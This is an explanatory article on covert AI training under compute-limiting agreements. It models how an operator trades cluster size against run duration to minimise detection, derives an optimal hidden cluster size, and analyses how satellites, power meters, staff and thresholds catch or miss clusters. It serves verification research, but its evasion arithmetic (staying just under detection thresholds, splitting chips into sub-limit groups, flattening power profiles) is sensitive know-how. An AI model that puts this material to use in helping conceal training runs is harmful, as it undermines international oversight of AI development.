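# Trading cluster size against run duration when training AI covertly

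## What does it mean to trade chips for time in a covert training run?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which specialised chips carry out in parallel over weeks or months. Several proposed international agreements would limit how many operations a party may use to train one model. A covert run is a training run that breaks such an agreement and that its operator hides from whoever checks compliance. This verifier may be another state, an international body or a national regulator.

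The operator of a covert run can do the same computation on many chips in a short time or on few chips over a long time. A large cluster draws more power, gives off more heat and needs more staff, so outsiders are more likely to notice it in any given month. A small cluster is harder to detect, but it has to stay hidden for years rather than months.

### Agreements that limit training compute

Most proposals count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a complete draft agreement of this type, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring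 for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

These limits are low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI projected that ten notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 would by 2030.

The draft agreement also prohibits clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think these rules can be checked because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. In November 2025, they wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

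A party might cheat on an agreement for much the same reason that it might refuse to sign one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, points out that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage. A government has a motive to train in secret if it suspects its rival of doing so, and even if it trusts its rival to hold back, it could gain a lead by breaking the rules, provided nobody finds out in time.

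Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposed deal in which the US and China would each move their chips into data centres that the other side can audit. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the plan, estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In its worst case, one side hides the remaining 1.5% and trains a military AI on them, and the group calculates that the cheater would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. These rough figures come from scenario modelling, and no one has yet carried out such a search for chips.

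### Declared and undeclared clusters

The United Nations (2025), in a paper on frontier AI, describes verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done, and includes the size and speed of training compute among the things to attest to. In practice this involves two different jobs, which Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calls by their arms control names. "Correctness" means that the chips the verifier knows about are doing what their owner declared, and "completeness" means that there are no other chips capable of training a model. Baker and colleagues likewise separate hidden uses of known data centres from hidden data centres.

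At a declared data centre, the verifier knows where to look and can install instruments. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether power readings could reveal training that an operator was trying to disguise. They split 24-hour power traces into five-minute windows and ran a detector on each in turn. In one case, the detector flagged 68% of runs within an hour, 95% within three hours and all within six. Under those conditions, a run lasting several weeks would almost certainly be detected.

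With an undeclared cluster, the verifier has to find the building before anyone can put a meter in it. The search relies on signatures, meaning anything observable that a hidden cluster gives off. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list the main sources that a state can use without the other side's permission:

- satellite and aerial images, including infrared images that show waste heat
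- data on electricity consumption
- customs records of chips and other components
- large or unusual financial transactions
- reports from employees, contractors or local residents.

None of these gives a reading every five minutes, and each can miss a covert run. There are also a great many places to search. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence service with legal powers and informants ought to do better. Still, a covert run on 20,000 chips would need only about 0.1% of the world's stock.

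Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as facilities shrink. Small facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to rule out. Monitoring chips inside declared facilities does not have this weakness, because the verifier checks each chip individually whatever the cluster's size.

The verifier cannot demand to see everything. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online publication on security policy, considers a US–China agreement under which each side declares its large training runs in advance. It argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that limiting the exposure leaves doubt. A realistic verifier therefore has some chance, well short of certainty, of finding a hidden cluster in a given year.

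### Compute, chip-years and duration

A chip-year is the work that one chip does in one year of running. If a training run needs W chip-years and the operator has N chips, the duration T in years is:

T = W / N

Halving the number of chips doubles the duration of the training run. This assumes that the chips run without interruption and work equally well in a cluster of any size.

The example from here on is a run of 10^27 FLOP, the largest that Parshall considers and a thousand times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that makes training faster. Parshall assumes that a training run achieves 40% of this peak, which is about 7.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 2.5 × 10^22 a year. At that rate, the run takes about 40,000 chip-years, which Parshall states as about 19,800 chips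 running for 740 days.

The table shows five ways to do that amount of work. The durations follow from T = W / N, and the power figures are the number of chips times Parshall's estimate of about 1.6 kW per chip, including cooling. The 20,000-chip row corresponds to a published example, and the other rows are derived from it.

| H100 chips (N) | Duration (T) | Average power, including cooling |
|---:|---:|---:|
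| 5,000 | 8 years | 8 MW |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 16 MW |
| 20,000 | 2 years | 32 MW |
| 40,000 | 1 year | 64 MW |
| 80,000 | 6 months | 128 MW |

Parshall compares 32 MW to the consumption of 26,000 American homes. Total energy is about 560 gigawatt-hours in every row, so a small cluster uses the same amount of electricity over more years, and the verifier sees a lower load for longer.

The top and bottom rows are less realistic than the middle ones, because better chips and methods would overtake an eight-year run, and a six-month run might finish before anyone could stop it. The table also treats the cluster as a single facility, although an operator could spread the chips over many sites with some loss of efficiency.

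The assumed number format affects how these figures compare with others. The draft agreement rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second, its speed with 16-bit numbers. At that speed and the same 40% utilisation, the example would need about 80,000 chip-years, and every duration in the table would double.

The other is power per chip. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but the server around it also powers processors, memory and fans. Parshall estimates that the server draws about 1 kW per chip during training and adds 60% for cooling, from a possible range of 30% to 110%. Across that range, 20,000 chips would draw between 26 and 42 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each. At Parshall's 1.6 kW per chip, 10 MW would supply only 6,250 chips. A detection threshold in megawatts can therefore correspond to quite different numbers of chips, depending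 on which conversion is used.

Newer chips also draw less power for the same computing capacity. Parshall calculates that an air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips provides about 18 H100-equivalents and draws about 18 kW, including cooling. At that rate, the two-year run would need around 20 MW instead of 32 MW. The most efficient designs use even less power, but they require liquid cooling, specialised equipment that a verifier could look for.

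The same arithmetic shows why an agreement might limit cluster size as well as total compute. On Parshall's assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban, needs about 40 chip-years. A single cluster at the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would take two and a half years to reach that threshold.

### Detection rate and cumulative hazard

To compare the rows of the table, the verifier needs to add up the risk of detection over time. The detection rate λ, also called the hazard, is the chance per unit of time that the verifier finds a run, given that it has not already found it. The rate is conditional because a verifier can discover a run only once.

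The cumulative hazard, written Λ, is the detection rate added up over the whole exposure. For a constant rate λ and an exposure of length T, it is λT. The chance of escaping detection for the whole period is e^(−Λ), and the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−Λ). The exponential appears because the operator has to escape detection in every short interval. With a constant rate, the chance of escaping in an interval of length Δt is about 1 − λΔt, and multiplying these chances over many short intervals gives e^(−λT).

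Suppose, purely for illustration, that the detection rate for the 20,000-chip cluster is 0.2 a year. Over two years the cumulative hazard is 0.4, so the chance of escaping detection is e^(−0.4), or 67%, and the chance of detection is 33%. The chance of detection is less than 40% because the second year's risk applies only to runs that survived the first. About 18% of runs would be detected in the first year, and 18% of the remaining 82%, or another 15%, in the second.

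The results from Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggest how well a constant detection rate can describe real measurements. If 68% of runs trigger the detector within an hour, the rate is about 1.1 an hour. At that rate, 97% of runs would trigger it within three hours and 99.9% within six, close to the 95% and 100% that they found. This match is weaker evidence for a constant rate than it seems, because each run in their test kept the same background and rhythm all day and the windows were not independent. They also measured a known facility continuously, whereas a search for hidden buildings may have long quiet periods and then a sudden tip-off.

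Suppose the operator moves from 20,000 chips to 10,000. The exposure grows from two years to four. If the detection rate stayed at 0.2 a year, the cumulative hazard would double to 0.8 and the chance of detection would rise from 33% to 55%. But the rate would probably fall, because the smaller cluster draws half the power and needs fewer people. Whether the operator gains depends on how far it falls. The same uncertainty affects whether the verifier should focus on methods that detect large sites quickly or methods that watch steadily for small ones over many years.

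Published work covers parts of this problem. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers an operator who uses fewer chips for longer while a verifier inspects chips at random, and finds that the change lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even for runs 100 times as long. That result depends on the verifier having a known stock of chips to sample from, which it lacks when the cluster is undeclared. Parshall considers undeclared clusters and varies the size and number of sites, but requires every run to finish within about two years. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how detection weakens as facilities shrink, but do not add up the risk over a run. No standard model appears to let size and duration vary together and include a detection rate that depends on cluster size.

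## When does a smaller cluster lower the total chance of detection?

A smaller cluster is safer for the operator only if the detection rate falls by a larger proportion than the number of chips. If the operator in the example halves the cluster to 10,000 chips and the detection rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1 a year, the cumulative hazard stays at 0.4 and the chance of detection stays at 33%. If the rate falls to 0.05, the hazard drops to 0.2 and the chance of detection to 18%. If the rate falls only to 0.15, the hazard rises to 0.6 and the chance of detection to 45%.

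### The detection rate per chip

Write λ(N) for the detection rate of a cluster of N chips. The run lasts W/N years, so the cumulative hazard is:

Λ = λ(N) × W/N = W × λ(N)/N

The model that the operator wants to train determines W, so the operator has the best chance of avoiding detection at the cluster size where λ(N)/N, the detection rate per chip, is lowest. With 20,000 chips and a detection rate of 0.2 a year, each chip-year adds 0.00001 to the cumulative hazard, and 40,000 chip-years add 0.4. The problem has the same form as finding the output at which a factory's average cost is lowest, with detection risk in place of money.

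This assumes an operator who cares only about escaping detection. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calls a similar operator a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply. A real operator also cares about when the model is ready. The formula covers only the training run. It omits the risk of detection while buying the chips and building the site, as well as the time a verifier needs to stop a run after finding it.

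The formulas in this section follow from the definitions of detection rate and duration, not from a published model. Perhaps the closest published model is Allison and Herzog's (2025) model of secret nuclear weapons programmes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They assume that states start such programmes at a rate of about 0.05 a year and that each programme has some chance of going undetected. Multiplying the rate by that chance and summing over ten years gives R, the expected number of undetected attempts. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R). If concealment and detection technology keep improving as they did from 2000 to 2020, R is 0.17 and the chance is 16%.

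Allison and Herzog's model uses an exponential in the same way as e^(−Λ), but its rate is for attempts, not detections. A programme's chance of discovery depends on the state of technology in the year of the attempt, not on the programme's size or duration, so the model cannot be used to compare a large, short programme with a small, long one.

### How steeply the detection rate grows with size

If doubling the number of chips less than doubles the monthly risk of detection, the larger cluster is less likely to be detected over the whole run, because doubling the chips also halves the time in hiding. The risk could grow this slowly if every site needs guards, an access road and a power connection whatever its size, so that neighbours of a small site have nearly as much to notice as neighbours of a large one.

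The detection rate could also be proportional to the number of chips, in which case cluster size doesn't affect the total chance of detection. For example, each technician might have the same small chance each year of reporting the project, and the operator might need one technician for every few hundred chips. Halving the cluster would then halve the number of people who know about the project but double the time they have to keep quiet, so the total person-years and the risk would stay the same.

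A smaller cluster lowers the total chance of detection when doubling the chips would more than double the detection rate. This can happen if a verifier needs two independent clues before acting, such as an odd pattern of electricity use and a tip from a resident. If doubling the cluster makes each clue twice as likely, getting both within the same short period becomes four times as likely. The larger cluster runs for half as long at four times the detection rate, so its cumulative hazard is twice as high.

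A power law covers all three possibilities:

λ = bN^β

The constant b sets the overall level of detection, and the size exponent β sets how steeply the rate grows. Doubling the chips multiplies the rate by 2^β. Putting this into the formula for the cumulative hazard gives:

Λ = W × b × N^(β−1)

Doubling the chips therefore multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^(β−1). This lowers the hazard when β is below 1, leaves it unchanged when β equals 1, and raises it when β is above 1.

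The next table applies this to the run of 40,000 chip-years. The rates are illustrative. Every column assumes a rate of 0.2 a year at 20,000 chips, and only β differs between columns.

| H100 chips (N) | Duration | Chance of detection, β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 8 years | 55% | 33% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 43% | 33% | 18% |
| 20,000 | 2 years | 33% | 33% | 33% |
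| 40,000 | 1 year | 25% | 33% | 55% |
| 80,000 | 6 months | 18% | 33% | 80% |

Random sampling of chips is a published example of β = 1, though the source does not describe it that way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a violation, assuming a deliberately high world stock of 2.5 billion chips. They would have to examine 580,000 chips if the violation used 10,000 chips for a year, and 58,000 if it used 100,000. For a fixed inspection effort, the detection rate is therefore proportional to N.

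On the same assumptions, about 144,000 examinations a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 40,000 chip-years, whether it used 5,000 chips or 80,000. This derived figure applies only if the cheater's chips are in the pool that inspectors sample, which excludes chips in undeclared clusters.

Staff could also expose an undeclared cluster. Baker and colleagues think checks that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, could remain effective even if a cheater spread training over thousands of consumer devices, because such a network would probably involve many accomplices. This supports a detection rate that rises with the number of people involved. But β may not be 1 for staffing, since a large data centre may need fewer people per chip than a small one.

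### Adding a baseline rate

The β = 2 column wrongly implies that a smaller cluster is always safer. A single chip would take 40,000 years to finish the run, and the formula puts its chance of detection over that period at 0.002%. This assumes that the detection rate falls to almost nothing for a very small cluster. But an official may still defect, a document may leak or an intelligence service may intercept a message, and none of these risks depends much on the number of chips.

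A baseline rate λ0 represents this part of the risk:

λ = λ0 + bN^β

The cumulative hazard then has two parts:

Λ = W × (λ0/N + bN^(β−1))

The baseline part, λ0/N, always falls as the cluster grows, because a larger cluster finishes sooner. If β is above 1, the size-dependent part rises as the cluster grows, because the cluster becomes more visible. The total risk is therefore lowest at an intermediate size.

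To find it, differentiate Λ with respect to N and set the result to zero. Dividing out W leaves:

−λ0/N² + b(β−1)N^(β−2) = 0

Multiplying by N² and rearranging gives b(β−1)N^β = λ0. The best size for the cheater, N*, is therefore:

N* = (λ0/(b(β−1)))^(1/β)

In the example, the baseline rate is 0.1 a year, and the size-dependent rate is also 0.1 a year at 20,000 chips. Both numbers are illustrative, and they add up to the same 0.2 a year as before.

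| H100 chips (N) | Duration | Chance of detection, β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 8 years | 70% | 63% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 49% | 45% | 39% |
| 20,000 | 2 years | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 40,000 | 1 year | 21% | 26% | 39% |
| 80,000 | 6 months | 14% | 22% | 57% |

With β = 2, the constant b is 0.1/20,000², or 2.5 × 10^(−10), and the formula gives N* = 20,000. A cluster of 5,000 chips now has a 57% chance of detection, compared with 10% when there was no baseline. Nearly all of that risk comes from the baseline, which at 0.1 a year over eight years contributes 0.8 to a cumulative hazard of 0.85.

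In their nuclear model, Allison and Herzog similarly never let the chance of detecting a programme fall below 10%, however good concealment becomes. That minimum is the same whether the programme lasts two years or eight. A baseline rate of 0.1 a year, by contrast, makes detection more likely the longer a cheater takes, with an 18% chance over two years and 55% over eight.

In the columns for β = 0.5 and β = 1, the largest cluster is always safest, so something else must limit its size, such as how many chips the operator can get without anyone noticing. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from production figures that about a million chips may be unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. *Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate that a secret project could have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of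 detection. Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

A million H100-equivalents would finish the 40,000 chip-years in about two weeks. A run that short would add little risk of detection, so most of the risk would come from acquiring and installing the chips.

### The condition at the best size

Making a cluster 1% larger shortens the run by about 1%. If the detection rate rises by less than 1%, the cumulative hazard falls, so the cluster is smaller than N*. If the rate rises by more than 1%, the cluster is larger than N*, and a smaller one would lower the cumulative hazard. At N*, the detection rate rises by exactly 1% and the two effects cancel.

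The formula for N* confirms this. At the best size, the size-dependent rate bN^β equals λ0/(β−1), so the total rate is λ0β/(β−1), and the size-dependent part is 1/β of that total. When the cluster grows by 1%, the size-dependent part rises by about β%, so the total rises by about β × 1/β, or 1%. (At β = 2 the exact figure is 1.005%, and the difference disappears for smaller steps.) The rule also holds for any smooth relationship between size and detection rate, so a verifier can apply it without assuming a power law.

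If several independent sources contribute to detection, their rates add up, and the steepness of the total rate is the average of their exponents, weighted by each source's share of that rate. The baseline counts as a source with an exponent of 0. In the β = 2 example, half the rate at 20,000 chips has an exponent of 0 and half has an exponent of 2. The average is 1, which is why 20,000 is the best size.

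Now suppose that the 0.2 a year at 20,000 chips consists of a baseline of 0.05, staff reports at 0.1 with an exponent of 0.5, and heat detection at 0.05 with an exponent of 2. The average exponent is 0.75, so a larger cluster would be safer. The best size is about 30,000 chips, where heat is a larger share of the total. A signature with an exponent of 2 therefore favours small clusters only if it accounts for much of the detection.

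The same is true of an exponent only slightly above 1. The table below keeps the illustrative rates at 20,000 chips and varies β.

| Size exponent (β) | Best size (N*) | Duration | Detection rate at N* | Chance of detection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1 | 162,000 | 3 months | 1.1 a year | 24% |
| 1.5 | 32,000 | 15 months | 0.3 a year | 31% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 2 years | 0.2 a year | 33% |
| 3 | 16,000 | 2.5 years | 0.15 a year | 31% |

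At β = 1.1, the operator would want the smallest possible cluster if there were no baseline, but with a baseline of 0.1 a year the best size is 162,000 chips, twice the largest cluster in the earlier tables. So a verifier who knows only that β is above 1 cannot tell whether to expect a large cluster or a small one.

### A bigger model means a longer run

The safest cluster size, N*, does not depend on the amount of work, W, because W multiplies the hazard at every cluster size by the same factor. Doubling the training compute raises the chance of detection, but that chance is still lowest with the same number of chips running for twice as long.

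Using 16-bit numbers would double the compute for the example run to about 80,000 chip-years. At β = 2, the best cluster size would still be 20,000 chips, but the run would take four years and the chance of detection would rise from 33% to 55%. On these assumptions, an agreement that makes cheaters use more compute also makes them somewhat more likely to be caught, because larger violations are exposed for longer.

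Concealment that wastes computing power has the same effect as training a bigger model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* found that the most effective disguise in a declared data centre requires 93% more compute to train an equally good model. If hiding an undeclared cluster required a similar increase in compute, the example run would need about 77,000 chip-years. The disguise would help the operator only if it cut the detection rate by more than 48%.

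The result that N* does not depend on W breaks down for small runs. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, needs only about 40 chip-years, so 20,000 chips would finish it in less than 18 hours. Nobody would hide 20,000 chips for such a short job, because getting them into place would be far riskier than using them. The result is a good guide only when the run is long enough to be the main source of risk.

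### How the verifier's choices move the optimum

The total chance of detection changes fairly slowly around its lowest point. With β = 2, a cheater who uses half or twice the best number of chips faces a 39% chance of detection instead of 33%. A cheater with only a rough idea of the verifier's abilities can therefore choose nearly as well as one who knows them exactly. This also makes it hard for the verifier to predict the size of a hidden cluster, since anything from 10,000 to 40,000 chips would be a sensible choice in the example.

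A verifier can try to raise the baseline rate, for example by protecting whistleblowers, or the size-dependent rate, for example by improving satellite coverage. Suppose the verifier quadruples the baseline rate from 0.1 to 0.4 a year, and β is 2. If the cheater stays at 20,000 chips, the chance of detection rises from 33% to 63%. A cheater who expects the change would move to 40,000 chips and finish in one year, with a 55% chance of detection.

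Quadrupling the size-dependent rate also leads to a 55% chance of detection once the cheater has adjusted, but the best cluster size falls to 10,000 chips and the run takes four years. Both policies catch the same share of cheaters, although those who escape get their model three years later under the second. For a verifier who mainly wants to delay a secret project, improving detection of large clusters is therefore worth more than one would judge from the detection probabilities alone.

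Increasing the baseline λ0 or b by the same percentage has an equal effect on detection only when β = 2. In general, once the cheater has chosen the best cluster size, the cumulative hazard is proportional to λ0^(1−1/β) × b^(1/β). With β = 3, a given percentage increase in the baseline adds about twice as much to the hazard as the same percentage increase in b, because the steeper curve already keeps the cheater's cluster small and its run long. With β close to 1, nearly all the benefit comes from increasing b.

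### When detection has a threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the operator makes no effort to hide them. Below that size detection becomes much harder, mainly because the cooling equipment starts to look like that of an ordinary building. This pattern is closer to a step than to the gradual improvement with size that a power law would imply.

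Their figure depends on one analysis, by Joshua Clymer, of an image classifier for data centres. The classifier identified every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. No facility fell between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results don't establish where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect.

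The results also measure the chance of recognising a facility in an image, not the rate of detection per year. To calculate that rate, a verifier would need to know how often it examines each place. Below the threshold, more frequent images may not help much, because if a building has no feature that identifies it, extra photographs add little.

To see how a threshold affects the cheater's choice, suppose the detection rate is 0.1 a year for clusters below 10,000 chips and 2 a year for clusters at or above that size. These rates are again illustrative.

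| H100 chips (N) | Duration | Cumulative hazard (Λ) | Chance of detection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 8 years | 0.8 | 55% |
| 9,900 | 4 years | 0.4 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 8 | over 99.9% |
| 20,000 | 2 years | 4 | 98% |
| 80,000 | 6 months | 1 | 63% |
| 200,000 | 10 weeks | 0.4 | 33% |

Below the threshold of 10,000 chips, the detection rate is constant and every extra chip shortens the run, so the total chance of detection falls steadily up to 9,900 chips. Adding another hundred chips makes detection almost certain, so the best size is just under the threshold. This would be true even if the detection rate below the threshold were zero, because the operator would still prefer to finish early. A threshold behaves like a power law with a very large β.

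Once a cluster is above the threshold, making it larger shortens the run without raising the detection rate any further, so the total risk starts to fall again, as the last row shows. The operator is as safe with 200,000 chips as with 9,900, and safer with more than 200,000. In general, if crossing the threshold multiplies the detection rate by some factor, here 20, then a cluster that many times the size of the threshold carries the same risk as one just below it. A verifier that relies on a threshold therefore has to find large sites within weeks or make it impossible to gather that many chips.

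The position of the threshold matters at least as much. Koopmanschap and Barten think active concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider 100,000 difficult. If the threshold were 100,000 chips and the baseline were still 0.1 a year, an operator just below the threshold would finish the example run in about five months, with a 4% chance of detection. If the threshold were 10,000 chips, an operator just below it would need four years for the same run, with a 33% chance of detection.

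Legal limits also create thresholds, such as the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster. According to *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a follow-up from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a cheater could split thousands of chips into groups just below that limit and train one model across them over the internet. If inspectors found one group, its owner could deny doing anything wrong.

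The draft already prohibited such networks, but this was hard to enforce. MIRI therefore added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory per cluster, the amount in 16 H100s. According to its simulations of distributed training, this nearly doubles the cheater's costs and requires five times as many groups. When the threshold is lowered, a cheater with a single hidden cluster runs it for longer. A cheater with a distributed network can instead keep its speed by adding sites, but someone has to install, maintain and keep secret each new one.

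## How do power, heat and staffing signals grow with cluster size?

The size exponent β differs between signatures. Doubling a cluster doubles its electricity use and heat output, but the detection rate may rise by much more or much less, depending on whether a satellite analyst can recognise the building, whether a utility notices an unusual customer, and how many people know about the project.

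The verifier's access also varies. A state can photograph another state's territory from orbit without permission. Flying over it requires access to its airspace, and getting electricity records requires the cooperation of its utilities, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. A regulator looking for a private company's cluster at home could use all three methods. If a foreign government is hiding the cluster, the verifier may have only satellites and human sources. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally.

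### Cooling equipment in satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove from the building. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this equipment as the main visible difference between a data centre and other buildings, and describe how it changes with scale.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Heat | Usual cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with equipment of that general kind |
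|---:|---:|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | 3% of all buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of all buildings |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and they are much more common on very large buildings. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have one. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 m², so a row of towers beside it looks out of place. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers resemble those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive exterior.

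The US has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so the 3% in the first row means that roughly 180,000 of the smaller ones have a cooling tower. An analyst therefore has to judge the size and position of the towers as well as find them. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is possible, because the towers for a 10 MW cluster stand on the ground in tall arrays, unlike the smaller rooftop units on ordinary buildings.

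Joshua Clymer's 2025 image classifier fits this account. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The largest it missed, at 3.2 MW, is too small for cooling towers to be worthwhile, and one of the two smallest was a university cluster. But four facilities are too few to show how poor detection is below 10 MW. Even with a 50% chance of spotting each one, the classifier would miss all four about once in 16 times.

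This threshold implies that the size exponent β is very large somewhere between 3.2 and 10 MW and near zero on either side. The only evidence is one study of facilities that nobody had tried to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten list active concealment among the questions that need more research.

As chips become more efficient, a cluster with more computing capacity can fit below the same power threshold. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in its directory of data centres, estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for computing equipment, or about 1.2 kW each. Epoch AI projects that it will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. 10 MW of computing equipment provides about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the first ratio and about 23,000 at the second. A verifier that relies on satellites would have to lower its detection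 threshold in megawatts every few years to keep finding clusters of the same capacity.

The Omaha entry also shows that once analysts know where a site is, they can estimate its power from the cooling equipment in satellite images. Finding the site is harder. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumours or existing databases. Epoch AI expects this to affect mostly sites below 100 MW, which is ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to succeed. An operator hiding a cluster would produce even fewer such reports.

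Infrared images could in principle reveal the heat itself. But Koopmanschap and Barten group infrared with ordinary satellite images, and the sizes they give come from the appearance of the cooling equipment rather than from temperature measurements, so their work doesn't support a separate exponent for heat.

### How many buildings look the same

Below the threshold, a verifier could still list the buildings that might contain a cluster and check them one by one. If the list has M buildings and the verifier can check C of them a year, it reaches any particular one at a rate of C/M a year. Fewer buildings resemble one that holds a larger cluster, so M shrinks and the detection rate rises as cluster size grows. The exponent of that rise depends on how quickly M shrinks.

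Three sets of published counts give a rough answer, though none of them was collected for this purpose:

- Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW and 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. A hundredfold increase in size therefore cuts the number by a factor of between 8 and 90, which gives a β of 0.4 to 1.0.
- Packaged air conditioning is about 14 times as common on US commercial buildings as central chillers. If these are the look-alikes for clusters of 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, β is about 1.2.
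- Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites use enough electricity to mask a 16-chip cluster, and fewer than 1,000 could mask one of 2,048 chips. This gives a β of at least 1.1.

When a verifier has to search through look-alike buildings, the yearly chance of detection grows roughly in proportion to cluster size (an exponent near 1), so cluster size makes little difference to the total chance of detection. A small cluster has more buildings to hide among, but its longer run gives the verifier more years to find the right one. This assumes that each check shows conclusively whether a building holds the cluster, which probably requires sending someone inside, since another satellite picture of an ordinary-looking chiller would not be enough.

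### A steady load on the electricity meter

Utilities, unlike satellites, can see how a customer's electricity use varies over the day. Most businesses use much more during opening hours than at night, while a training cluster runs around the clock. Engineers measure this variation with the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. It is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a cluster that trains continuously.

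Parshall considers a site with 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that would escape registration under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Including cooling, the site would draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households use. That practically rules out a home, but about 943,000 commercial buildings, 16% of the total, have an average load above 25 kW.

The load factor narrows this down much further. In a sample of 796 metered buildings with an average load of 50 kW or more, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. Applied to the whole country, that share would leave about 3,700 buildings for a closer look. In a national computer model of 492,000 buildings of that size, only seven or eight were above 0.9. Neither number is firm, because Parshall took the metered sample from whatever buildings had data available, but even 3,700 buildings are few enough to check.

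Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic, arguing that a steady 100 kW load blends in with millions of mid-size customers, including telephone exchanges and businesses with a lot of refrigeration. Even at 10 MW, a cluster resembles a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a paper mill. Parshall's measurements suggest that very flat loads are rarer among ordinary buildings than this implies, but the samples contain almost no industrial sites and exclude sites such as pumping stations, which have a meter but no building. Across the whole grid, very flat loads are probably more common than in Parshall's samples but rarer than Koopmanschap and Barten imply.

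An operator could try to avoid a flat power profile by running only half the time, but the run would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips. Utilities also have experience with this kind of search. British Columbia's power company cut electricity theft by more than 80%, at a time when Parshall estimates that illegal cannabis farms there each used 20 to 40 kW.

If even a 16-chip site stands out on its own meter, larger sites are only slightly easier to detect, and β is close to 0. Suppose a monthly check of meter data has a 50% chance of flagging a site, whatever its size. An 80,000-chip run lasting six months would have a 98% chance of detection. A 5,000-chip run lasting eight years would go through 96 checks, so its chance of detection would be even higher. Such checks work best against small, slow runs, which satellites are least able to find.

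Finding a cluster through its metered power use works only if the verifier can trust the meter data. Parshall considers a domestic search in which the government, not the cluster's operator, controls the grid. A government hiding its own cluster could withhold or alter the records. Parshall also leaves out clusters with their own generators. These would not appear on a utility's meters, although the generators need fuel and give off heat.

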